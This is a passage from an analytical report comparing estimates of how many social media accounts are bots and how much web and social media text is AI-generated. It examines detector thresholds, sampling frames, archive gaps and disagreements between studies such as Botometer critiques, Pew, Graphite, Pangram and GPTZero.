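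During the Musk dispute, Varol made a new estimate with a faster version of Botometer that uses only profile information. It put the share of bots at 8.6%, 16.5% or about 20%, depending on how the calculation treated deleted accounts. Varol suggests that Twitter's figure is lower partly because its daily users include people who log in only to read. This could explain most of the gap. If only about 19% of daily users post, as Similarweb estimated, and all the bots do, then bots that are 5% of daily users make up more than a fifth of the accounts that post. Twitter's 5%, Varol's 16.5% and the 20% that Musk suggested could therefore all be roughly right.

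The statisticians Soumendra Lahiri and Dhrubajyoti Ghosh at Washington University in St. Louis made a higher estimate. Their results suggest that most Twitter users are bots, according to the university's article *Are bots winning the war to control social media?*. Using about two million tweets over six weeks, they estimated that bots made up 25% to 68% of the accounts discussing particular issues, depending on the time and the topic. Such issues can attract far more bots than the rest of the platform. Their method looks for accounts that don't follow a human daily rhythm and that use few distinct words. They report an accuracy of up to 98%, but a person who mostly retweets, or who tweets about only one subject, may also use few distinct words.

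| Estimate | Accounts counted | What counts | Treatment of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2013 to 2022: under 5% | Monthly users, later daily users | False or spam accounts | Warns that the share could be higher |
| Varol and colleagues, 2017: 9% to 15% | English-language accounts that tweeted about once a day | Accounts that behave like bots | Varies the training examples |
| Varol, 2022: 8.6% to 20% | Accounts in an archive of tweets from summer 2021 | Accounts that behave like bots | Varies the treatment of deleted accounts |
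| Lahiri and Ghosh: 25% to 68% | Accounts tweeting on particular topics | Automated accounts | Reports accuracy only |
| Facebook, 2018 to 2020: about 16% | Monthly users | Duplicate or false accounts | Warns that the share could differ significantly |

### The dispute over Botometer

Hundreds of studies have used Botometer to count bots in political and health debates. Gallwitz and Kreil found no social bots among the accounts they inspected, and they argue that most of the accounts these studies counted as bots belonged to people.

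Keller and Klinger (2019) reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of seven German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. In one of their tests, Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers in May 2019 and ran Botometer with the same threshold, a score of 0.76. It flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts (51.8%), and would have flagged 67% at the more common threshold of 0.5. They then checked 109 of the flagged accounts, evenly spaced along the list, and judged every one to be a false alarm. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave almost any account with a single tweet a very high score.

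Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the 109 flagged accounts they inspected, but there could still be some among the rest. Dividing 3 by 109 gives an upper limit of about 2.8% of the flagged accounts, or roughly 7,400, which is 1.4% of all the followers. This limit excludes any bots that Botometer missed, because Gallwitz and Kreil didn't inspect unflagged accounts. Their best guess of zero bots assumes that Botometer does no worse than chance.

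They also inspected 121 of the accounts that Botometer had flagged in a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020), where it flagged 3.9% of 5.1 million accounts. Humans ran 116 of them with no sign of automation, and many were doctors or scientists. The other five were harmless bots, such as a feed of Dutch research vacancies. If the sample is typical, Botometer correctly flagged 0.16% of all the accounts in the study as bots.

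Gallwitz and Kreil report that other researchers reached similar conclusions. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran Botometer on five sets of verified bots and verified humans, and concluded that most studies using it unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans. L. He and colleagues (2021) checked 500 random accounts from the debate about masks during the pandemic. Botometer flagged 29 of them, but the researchers found no bots. This is better evidence about prevalence than the checks of flagged accounts, because the random sample also included accounts that Botometer had cleared. If the researchers could recognise bots, at most about 0.6% of the accounts in that debate were bots.

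Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that Gallwitz and Kreil misjudged Botometer. Two members of the group, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped build the tool. Their main objection is to the definition of a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil looked for automated accounts that pretend to be human and manipulate opinion, whereas Cresci, Yang and colleagues count any partly automated account, even that of a person whose Instagram posts automatically appear on Twitter.

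This explains only some of the false alarms. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts in the German sample that had posted through Instagram, Facebook or a game app. Even if all eight counted as bots, only 7% of the flagged accounts would be correctly labeled, and bots would make up about 4% of the parties' followers, far below 51.8%. A definition this broad also includes many accounts unrelated to the manipulation that made people worry about bots.

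Cresci and colleagues raise several other objections:

- **Choice of test accounts.** Gallwitz and Kreil showed that Botometer flagged 47% of members of the US Congress in 2018. Cresci and colleagues say that staff usually run such accounts with special software, so they are a poor test of how Botometer treats ordinary users. The German followers and the vaccine tweeters are better evidence.
- **Version.** Gallwitz and Kreil used a later Botometer model than Keller and Klinger. This may well be why the figure rose from 9.9% to 51.8%. But if a new version can multiply the answer by five, neither figure is reliable until someone measures the errors of each version on these accounts.
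- **Sample size.** Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the accounts. This matters little, because the precision of a sample depends on how many accounts are in it and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they are.
- **Missing accounts.** Cresci and colleagues say that Gallwitz and Kreil treated suspended accounts as human. In the vaccine study they left out 11 deleted accounts, which amounts to assuming that these resembled the others. If all 11 had been bots, 12% of the flags would have been right instead of 4%.

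Cresci and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector and then condemned a whole field. Platforms have removed networks of malicious bots that researchers found, often by looking for groups of accounts that act together. But finding some bots doesn't show how many there are. Cresci and colleagues also list the 2017 estimate among findings that have held up over time, citing the platforms' own reports, although Twitter's reports still gave a figure of less than 5%.

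### How the threshold changes the answer

Botometer's developers don't recommend just counting the accounts above a fixed score. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) explains that a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that an account is a bot. It advises researchers to choose a threshold using accounts they have labeled by hand from their own data, or at least to repeat the analysis with several thresholds. In the paper's example, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about two cryptocurrencies than of the tweets about Apple's shares when the threshold was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7.

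The threshold can change an estimate of prevalence even more. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots, and a detector scores them all:

| Accounts counted as bots | Bots flagged (of 50) | Humans flagged (of 950) | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 45 | 95 | 14.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 35 | 38 | 7.3% |
| Score above 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 2.5% |

The true share is 5% in every row. Gallwitz and Kreil call the usual procedure circular, because researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and then find many. Botometer's own probability score has a related problem, because it assumes that 15% of accounts are bots, a number from the 2017 estimate.

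The circularity affects raw counts, but an analyst who knows the error rates at a given threshold can avoid it by correcting the count. For the middle row, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.073 − 0.04) / (0.70 − 0.04), or 5%, and the other two rows also give 5%. To get those error rates, the analyst has to label some of the study's own accounts by hand, which both sides of the dispute recommend.

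### What language models changed

Detectors from this period relied partly on signs that language models can remove. Lahiri explained that bots have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases because somebody has to program what they say. That was reasonable for scripted bots, but a bot that uses a language model can write a new post every time, in the style of a particular kind of person. Its timing and its network of followers may still reveal it, though an operator can also make it post at irregular times and stop at night.

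Detectors got worse as bots changed, even before language models. The program built by Varol and colleagues had a 95% chance of scoring a random bot above a random human when tested on the older bots it had learned from, and an 85% chance on newer accounts. The older bots mostly scored around 0.9 and the newer ones around 0.6, closer to the human scores. All the labelled accounts that Yang and colleagues list as training data for Botometer's fourth version come from work published by 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Cresci and colleagues note that AI-powered bots evade current detectors.

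The share of accounts flagged as bots can fall while the true share rises if detectors miss more bots. In the example with 1,000 accounts, a threshold of 0.7 caught 70% of the 50 bots, and the flagged share was 7.3%. Suppose the number of bots doubles to 100, but they now use language models and the detector catches only 30% of them. It flags 30 bots and 36 of the 900 humans, so the flagged share falls to 6.6%. Running a text detector on the posts would not solve this, because it would also flag people who write with a chatbot.

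Digg, a site where users share links, shut its app and laid off staff in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that spammers had arrived within hours of Digg's test launch, and that the company blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts". This is some evidence that such accounts are now a serious problem, but Digg was explaining a business failure, and the statement Rogelberg quotes doesn't include how many of its accounts were bots or how many of those used language models. Counting such accounts on X from outside has become harder since 2023, when the company ended free data access for researchers.

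### Automated web traffic

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors, and its network covers more than 20% of the web, according to the company's report *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). By its own count, it handled an average of 81 million requests a second in 2025. In early June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, which he had expected to happen in 2027, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) put the bot share at 57.4%. By 25 August it was 61.9%, according to Rogelberg.

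These are requests for HTML, the file that contains a web page's text and structure, according to the description of Cloudflare's chart quoted in Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026). Rogelberg incorrectly describes them as search requests. Bots made 35.5% of requests of every kind in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?*, which uses Cloudflare's data.

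The two figures can differ this much because a person's browser also downloads the images, scripts and other files a page needs, while a bot collecting only text can skip them. Suppose people open 40 pages and their browsers fetch two more files for each, while bots fetch 60 pages and no other files. Bots then make 60 of the 100 page requests (60%), but only 60 of the 180 total requests (33%). Since May 2026, Cloudflare has let users of its chart choose which types of content to include.

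Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99. According to its documentation, *Bot classes*, scores below 30 count as bots and the rest as human. The published bot share is therefore the share of requests scored below 30, and it would change if Cloudflare moved the threshold. Some requests are also hard to classify as bot or human. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the examples of an executive whose browser summarises the news and a fan who automates the purchase of concert tickets. In both cases, software sends the requests for a person who wants the result.

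Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any traffic that isn't human, including search engines' crawlers and simple scripts. SiliconANGLE's headline is therefore wrong to attribute the majority to AI agents alone. By TechnologyChecker's tally, Google sent 26.9% of third-quarter requests from bots that Cloudflare has verified, Meta 17.1%, Anthropic 8.8% and OpenAI 5.6%. Weiss and colleagues report that in June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. These programs mostly read the web, and websites refused 37% of crawler requests in the third quarter.

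The bots' share of traffic can also rise because human traffic falls, even if bot traffic doesn't change. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year, as people get answers from AI tools instead of visiting websites. If people and bots each send a site 50 requests, and human requests then fall by 40% to 30, the bots' share rises from 50% to 62.5%.

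Traffic is therefore a poor measure of the number of automated accounts or the amount of AI-generated content. Some requests from bot accounts may even count as human, because operators can run the accounts through cheap or virtual mobile phones, as Cresci and colleagues point out.

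## How much of the web's text is AI-generated?

To measure authorship instead of traffic, researchers run a detector on text from archived web pages. Three of the 2026 studies that did this have come up already: the Pew study by Bestvater and colleagues, and those by Dolezal and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues. The fourth is *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors through search engines.

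| Study | Archive and sample | Detector and rule | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Wayback Machine (the Internet Archive's store of old web pages): English pages first archived from August 2022 to May 2025, one per site | Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph, if it has at least 100 words; counts AI-generated and AI-assisted | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | Common Crawl: 55,400 English articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; counts articles that are mostly AI | 49.9% in early 2026 |
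| Bestvater and colleagues | Common Crawl: 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls | Open Pangram on all the page's text; counts scores of 0.2 or more | 10% in July 2026, and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl: 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls | Open Pangram and Binoculars on main text of at least 500 characters, corrected for errors | 23.6% in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages |

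### Why the headline figures differ

Graphite and Dolezal and colleagues estimate the AI-generated share of new pages, while the 10% and 23.6% figures cover existing pages of any age. The Pew study has a figure of each kind. If 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release were AI-written, and no older ones were, a total of 10% would mean that only 29% of pages are that new. That seems too low given how quickly pages disappear. In the repeated crawls of German university websites by Paris and colleagues, 27% of pages vanished each year, and at that rate less than a third of the pages from late 2022 would still exist. A likelier explanation for the gap between 35% and 10% is that undated pages contain less AI text than dated ones. Dated pages are often articles and blog posts, while many undated ones are home pages or product lists.

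Graphite's figure is higher partly because Graphite sampled only articles. Each page had at least 100 words, a publication date and a hidden label identifying it as an article to search engines. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap between Pew and Graphite to this restriction, because Pew also scored forums, home pages and category pages. Publishers that add such labels tend to care about search traffic, so Graphite's sample probably contains more commercial writing than a random set of articles would.

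Even the two flow estimates of the AI share disagree: for early 2025, Graphite estimates 49.6% and Dolezal and colleagues estimate about 35%. Dolezal and colleagues date a page by when the Internet Archive first saved it, which lowers their estimate because a page from 2015 that the archive discovered in 2025 counts as new. They also count only one page per site, which probably raises their estimate because small sites count as much as huge ones and AI text is more common on small sites.

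Bestvater and colleagues note that their 35% for dated pages is in line with the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures cover different periods. Pew's figure pools everything published between December 2022 and July 2026. The share that Dolezal and colleagues found rose from about zero in late 2022 to 35% in mid-2025, so pooling their data would give a figure well below 35%.

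### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues have the largest sample and the only one that covers every language. From each crawl, they drew up to 20,000 domains (website names such as example.com), grouped by how well other sites link to them, and then drew random pages from each domain. They included all the roughly 900 most-linked domains, because a random draw would have included almost none. To correct for this imbalance, they weighted each kind of page by its actual share of the archive.

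For August 2026 they estimate that AI text appears on:

- 32.8% of pages in English only, 20.2% of pages in English and another language, and 17.0% of pages with no English
- 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages, and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages
- 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more, and 15.2% of those under 150 words

Most of the growth comes from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least-linked groups of domains hold 70.5% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. These differences mostly remain when Visokay and colleagues compare similar pages. For example, the gap between .com and .gov pages narrows from 23.6 to 18.9 points when both have the same mix of languages, lengths and link ranks.

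The figure for pages without English is the least certain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of the model that fitted the data reasonably well. Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists English as the open detector's only language.

The correction for false positives is also incomplete. The model's estimate of the AI share is about 2% for December 2021 and between 0.8% and 4.9% for 2019, depending on how well linked the sites were, although the true share was close to zero at both times. One or two percentage points of the 23.6% may therefore be human text.

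### A threefold gap in the same archive

The differences described so far don't explain why two studies disagree about English pages. Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages collected about a month apart, and their estimates were 10% and 32.8%. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since a sample of 10,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The later study found that the share among English-only pages rose 10.8 points a year, so the extra month explains less than one point.

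Some of the gap may come from what counts as an English page. If Pew's sample included pages in English and another language, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be about 28%.

**Minimum length and text extraction** have the largest effect. Visokay and colleagues scored only each page's main text, without menus and footers, and left out the 42% of captures that had too little of it. Pew scored all the text on a page and set no minimum length. If the dropped pages contained no AI text, the share of all English pages would be 0.58 × 32.8%, or 19%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% falls below it. The difference in denominators accounts for 14 to 20 of the 23 points between the two estimates, leaving 3 to 9 unexplained.

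Correcting for AI text that the detector misses explains very little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues don't report their model's final sensitivity for English pages, but their other results imply it. They report that sensitivity plus specificity minus one reached 0.97 for some kinds of English page, so sensitivity on those pages before 2022 must have been at least 97%. The model then lowers it to about 93% for later pages. Dividing by 0.93 adds only about 2 points to the English figure. Using Open Pangram's 72% sensitivity from the RAID benchmark instead would raise the figure to about 42% and widen the gap.

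Improper weighting can't explain the gap either. The sample contains extra pages from well-linked sites, where AI text is rarer, so this error would have made the 32.8% estimate too low.

Weighting does explain part of the gap between the two studies on old pages, which contained almost no AI text. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, but 4.5% of the other study's English-only pages from before 2022. The 4.5% is unweighted, and false positives were most common on well-linked sites (7.9% in the top group, against 2.7% in the bottom one). Weighting the six groups by their share of all pages reduces it to about 3.2%. Adding back the short pages, and assuming that the detector would flag none of them, reduces it to 1.9%. That is still almost twice Pew's rate, so the studies must differ in something other than the amount of AI text. The main candidates are the score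 threshold and the text that the detector received.

**The score thresholds** are hard to compare because only Pew published its number. Pew's Bestvater and colleagues chose 0.2 so that their totals would match those from Pangram 3.3, a commercial version. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which used the same open model, counted scores below 0.16 as human, scores up to 0.63 as edited and higher ones as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues set their threshold on benchmark texts. If it is well below 0.2, it would add lightly edited pages and false positives, raising the flagged share of both old and new pages.

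Matching the totals also doesn't mean that the two Pangram versions flagged the same pages. Pew reports that they agreed on 96% of pages, but mostly on pages both labeled human. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both versions flagged equal numbers of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.4% of pages and that only about 3.4% were flagged by both. When one version flagged a page, the other also flagged it about 63% of the time.

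**Menus and footers** could lower Pew's figure further. If a page has 300 words of AI-written article and 300 words of navigation, cookie notices and links, the detector scores the mixture, which may look more human than the article alone. Dolezal and colleagues tested something similar by wrapping AI text in a web page's code. Pangram v3's scores didn't change, but Binoculars caught 88.6% of the wrapped texts, down from 100%. However, code differs from human-written menus, and they didn't test the open version. Neither Pew nor Visokay and colleagues report scoring the same pages with and without the surrounding text.

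The gap is also proportionally wider where AI text is rare. On .com pages, the figure from Visokay and colleagues is about three times the Pew figure for the first half of 2026 (29.5% against 9.4%), and on .edu and .gov pages it is at least six times as high. Leftover false positives would produce this pattern, because they add a few points everywhere, which is a larger proportional increase where the true share is small. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the domain figures cover different languages and dates.

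The difference in denominators leaves a factor of between 1.3 and 1.9 unexplained. Running both procedures on the same 10,000 pages would probably settle it. Until then, which figure to use depends partly on the question. Pew's 10% covers everything a crawler fetches, including pages with almost no prose, while 32.8% covers pages with a substantial passage of text.

### Has the growth stopped?

Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, reached 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

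Both could be right to some extent, because the AI share of an archive keeps changing after the AI share of new pages has levelled off. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages, of which 120 are AI-written. Each year a random quarter of the pages disappear and 250 new ones replace them, half of them AI-written. The archive has 215 AI pages after one year and 286 after two. Its AI share rises by 9.5 points in the first year and 7.1 in the second, and should keep rising more slowly each year if the AI share of new pages stays flat.

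The growth rate of the stock is roughly the share of pages replaced each year multiplied by the gap between the AI share of new pages and that of existing ones. For English pages, this gap averaged about 26 points in both periods:

| | February 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of new articles (Graphite, approximate average) | 35% | 50% |
| AI share of existing English-only pages (average) | 9% | 24% |
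| Gap | 26 points | 26 points |
| Measured growth a year | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Share of pages replaced each year, if the rest is right | About 26% | About 42% |

The plateau Graphite found would therefore imply steady growth, not growth that is 60% faster. The faster growth may come from websites publishing more pages or using AI to rewrite old ones. AI may also be spreading on pages that Graphite excludes, such as small businesses' service pages, which fits the finding that the least-linked sites drive the growth.

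Detector errors in either study are another possibility. In Graphite's own tests, its detectors wrongly flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed at most 4.9% of articles by any of three models. Correcting for these rates changes the 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite's AI test articles came from a simple prompt with no human editing, and only from models available by early 2026. If people are switching to models that are harder to detect, or editing more, the true share could be rising while the flagged share stays flat.

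But false positives may be rising. In the pilot that allowed the false-positive rate to change over time, Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share fell toward the end of the period instead of growing faster.

Pew's data mostly support the acceleration. The flagged share of .com pages rose from 5.5% to 6.6% to 9.4% over three half-years to early 2026, but these figures come from the same detector, so they aren't independent evidence. Bestvater and colleagues also counted features of the text without a detector, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 6.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The frequency of a list of words typical of AI writing barely changed, from 24.8 to 26.0. The rise in em dashes could mean that AI text increased, and the steady word frequency could mean that it plateaued, but newer models may use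 more dashes and fewer of the listed words.

Graphite suggests the plateau happened because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. It hasn't tested that explanation directly, and it has an interest in the subject because it sells search marketing.

### Newspapers

The share can be much lower when publishers have editors. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The total is about 9%, compared with Graphite's figure of about 50% for articles published around then. Pangram's false-positive rate on news is well under 1%, so false positives explain little of the 9%, though it may have missed some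 AI articles.

The 9% average covers newspapers with very different rates. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Rates were above 15% at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% at Hearst's. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Guest contributors, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of those opinion pieces.

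Pangram flagged 8% of the English newspaper articles and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Visokay and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the web. Machine translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the newspaper gap. When Russell and colleagues used a language model to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the AI scores fell more often than they rose. The web and newspaper results don't necessarily conflict, since small Spanish-language newsrooms in the United States are a tiny part of the non-English web.

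Readers usually can't check for themselves whether text is AI-generated. Russell and colleagues manually examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, and only 7 disclosed it.

### What the archives leave out

Common Crawl probably under-represents sites with paywalls as well as pages behind logins, as Bestvater and colleagues note. Large newspapers often have paywalls and use little AI, so under-representing them would make the estimated AI share slightly too high.

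Spam is also missing, because Common Crawl has changed its crawling rules over the years to avoid link farms, which are sites that exist to push other sites up the search rankings. According to Visokay and colleagues, it doesn't crawl link-farm domains that have no outgoing links. These sites are likely to contain mass-produced AI text, so leaving them out could make the estimate too low. Whether to include them depends on whether the goal is to measure what is on the web or what people might plausibly read.

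The Wayback Machine is a different sampling frame with its own gaps, and Dolezal and colleagues restricted it further. They excluded addresses more than three levels deep, which removes many forum threads and product pages. They also used only the first saved copy of each page, so if a company had AI rewrite its old website in 2024, the site would still count as human-written.

### The forecast of 90%

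A widely repeated claim is that AI will have made 90% of online content by 2026. People usually attribute it to Europol, the EU's police agency, which published the figure in a 2022 report on deepfakes and credited it to unnamed experts. The original source appears to be a 2020 book about deepfakes by Nina Schick. The figure was a guess made before ChatGPT existed, and it covered images, audio and video as well as text.

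None of the estimates for text comes close to 90%. The highest is Graphite's 50%, which covers only new articles. For the true share of those articles to be 90%, Graphite's detectors would have to miss about 45% of the AI-generated ones. Detectors do miss that many when a new model writes very differently from earlier ones, but Graphite's missed under 5% of articles written by three of the leading models of early 2026.

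The forecast is even less plausible for the web as a whole, because people wrote many of its pages before ChatGPT's release. If about 30% of today's pages date from before then, as the German university crawls suggest, AI could have written at most about 70%, unless it also rewrote many of the older pages.

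## How much of what is posted on social media is AI-generated?

The web archives described in the last section leave out most social media, so researchers have to collect posts in other ways. Most posts are too short for detectors to judge reliably, and people outside the platforms can rarely draw a random sample. The largest recent figures come from two companies that sell AI detectors and collect posts through their customers' browsers.

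Researchers usually drop short posts, which removes much of a platform's content. Wu and colleagues dropped LinkedIn posts under 50 words, which were 29% of the 1.4 million they had collected. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, kept only Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens, which excluded 76% of 38 million.

A weak detector can flag many posts as AI-generated when almost none are, even if short posts are excluded. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran four research detectors on Reddit comments of more than 50 tokens from 2019, when almost none could have been AI-generated. The detectors flagged between 9% and 73% of them, depending on the detector and the forum. On a forum for US Democrats, the detector Binoculars flagged 15.2% of the 2019 comments and 15.1% of those from 2024.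 Because the rate did not rise, the 2024 figure is not evidence that language models wrote about one comment in seven. They also tested tweets and found that false positives were more common on these shorter texts.

Getting a random sample is hard because platforms rarely let outsiders see a list of all posts. Reddit is a partial exception, since La Cava and colleagues could use an archive of everything posted in the 51 forums they studied. Wu and colleagues had to use a commercial database of LinkedIn activity. They started with a random sample of its posts, then added others that the people who wrote those posts had recently written, commented on or reacted to. Half of the posts they scored had at least 76 reactions and comments, so their sample probably over-represents popular posts.

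### What people with a detector installed see

Pangram and GPTZero both offer browser extensions that label posts as a user scrolls past them. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports results from Pangram's extension for 1,002,627 posts and comments from April to June 2026. The extension skips anything under 50 words and shares data only from users who agree to it. Pangram labelled 13.8% of the items as fully AI-generated, and 25.7% of those over 250 words.

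GPTZero's sample is much larger, with 43 million distinct posts that users scanned between 23 February and 31 October 2026 (Cui, 2026, *Scrolling through ghosts*). From July to October, GPTZero flagged 18% of posts on five social networks as AI, including 42% of LinkedIn posts. The table shows these results beside Pangram's figures by post length, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. GPTZero's figures for Medium and Substack are from the Russian news site SecurityLab.

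| Platform | Pangram, 50 to 250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| Facebook | not scanned | not scanned | 25% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | not scanned | not scanned | about 5% |

The two companies use different detectors, so their broad agreement makes it less likely that a fault in one product explains the results. But both samples consist of people who chose to install an AI detector, which could bias both results in the same way.

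Spero, Pangram's chief executive, said in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high, because people may install a detector when their feeds are already full of AI text, and heavy LinkedIn users have the most reason to.

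The extensions also count each post once, however many users scrolled past it, so they measure the AI share of posts that at least one volunteer saw, not the share of views that went to AI posts. SecurityLab reports that GPTZero's users ran nearly 69 million scans on the 43 million posts, so some posts had several readers in the sample. This method favours popular posts compared with a random sample of everything published, but gives them less weight than a count of views would.

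The sample is also limited because, according to GPTZero's help page, the extension works only for logged-in users and allows those on the free plan 100 scans an hour. Free users who scroll quickly therefore contribute only the first part of each hour's reading.

### The mix of platforms and posts

Overall figures depend heavily on which platforms the volunteers use. LinkedIn made up a third of the items in Pangram's sample but 62% of those Pangram flagged. Without LinkedIn, the share flagged would fall from 13.8% to about 8%.

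The same problem affects GPTZero's trend. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the flagged share was about 10% early in the year on LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and 19% by July on those three plus Facebook and YouTube. If AI text made up a constant 42% of LinkedIn posts and 5% of Reddit posts, increasing LinkedIn's share of a sample from those two platforms from 20% to 40% would raise the AI share of the sample from 12.4% to 19.8%.

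Part of the rise seems real, or at least can't come from adding platforms, because GPTZero's share for LinkedIn alone rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). However, the extension was new in February, and people who installed it in June may read different posts from the first users.

Since July the overall share has stayed between 18% and 19%. GPTZero attributes this to measures that platforms have taken against AI content. LinkedIn announced in May that it would try to discourage such content, but its flagged share was still 42% from July to October. As with Graphite's plateau, people may also have switched to models that the detector misses more often.

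The estimated AI share also depends on whether it includes comments. Pangram labelled 11.6% of Reddit's top-level posts as AI, but replies made up 72% of the Reddit items it scanned, and it labelled 98.1% of those replies as human. Reddit's AI share is therefore about 12% for top-level posts alone and about 4% with replies included. On LinkedIn, top-level posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but only because they are longer. Among items of similar length, comments were slightly more likely to be AI-generated.

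### Why long posts look more artificial

SecurityLab reports that GPTZero flagged 5% of posts of up to 300 characters, 28% of those with 600 to 1,000, and 38% of those with 1,000 to 2,000. The share fell to 26% for posts over 5,000 characters. The extension doesn't classify very short messages, but GPTZero's help page doesn't list a minimum length. Since 300 characters is about 50 words, GPTZero evidently scores many posts that Pangram would skip.

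People have more reason to ask a chatbot for a long post than for a one-line reply, so some of this pattern must be real. But detectors also miss more AI text in short posts. If AI wrote 20% of posts at every length, and a detector caught a quarter of the short AI posts and nearly all of the long ones, it would flag 5% of all short posts and almost 20% of all long ones. So we can't tell from GPTZero's 5% whether AI text is rare among short posts or just hard to detect.

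A figure for long posts is difficult to extend to a whole platform. Wu and colleagues' detector classified 23.2% of LinkedIn posts with at least 50 words as AI-generated. The share of all posts would be 16.5% if none of the shorter posts were AI-generated, and 23.2% if shorter posts were AI-generated at the same rate as longer ones.

### LinkedIn at 23%, 42% and 81%

There are more estimates for LinkedIn than for any other platform. The highest is from the detection company Originality.ai, whose *LinkedIn AI Content Study* classified 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". It used the same method as the company's earlier work, which counted any post scoring at least 0.5 as likely AI, according to PPC Land's *Over half of LinkedIn posts are now likely AI*.

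| Source | Posts | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, June 2025 to February 2026 | Open Pangram's highest class | 23.2% |
| Spero | Posts that Pangram's volunteers saw, April to June 2026 | Fully AI-generated | 30% (up to 250 words), 41% (longer) |
| Cui | Posts that GPTZero's users saw, July to October 2026 | Labelled AI | 42% |
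| *LinkedIn AI Content Study* | 5,000 public posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, July 2026 | Score of 0.5 or more | 81.2% |

The first three estimates could be consistent if AI writing on LinkedIn grew quickly in the first half of 2026, but the 81.2% estimate doesn't fit with them. False positives alone are unlikely to explain it, since Originality.ai's detector rarely flagged human text as AI-generated in Epoch AI's test. The nine topics may attract more AI writing than others, or the detector may count posts that people wrote and then polished with a chatbot.

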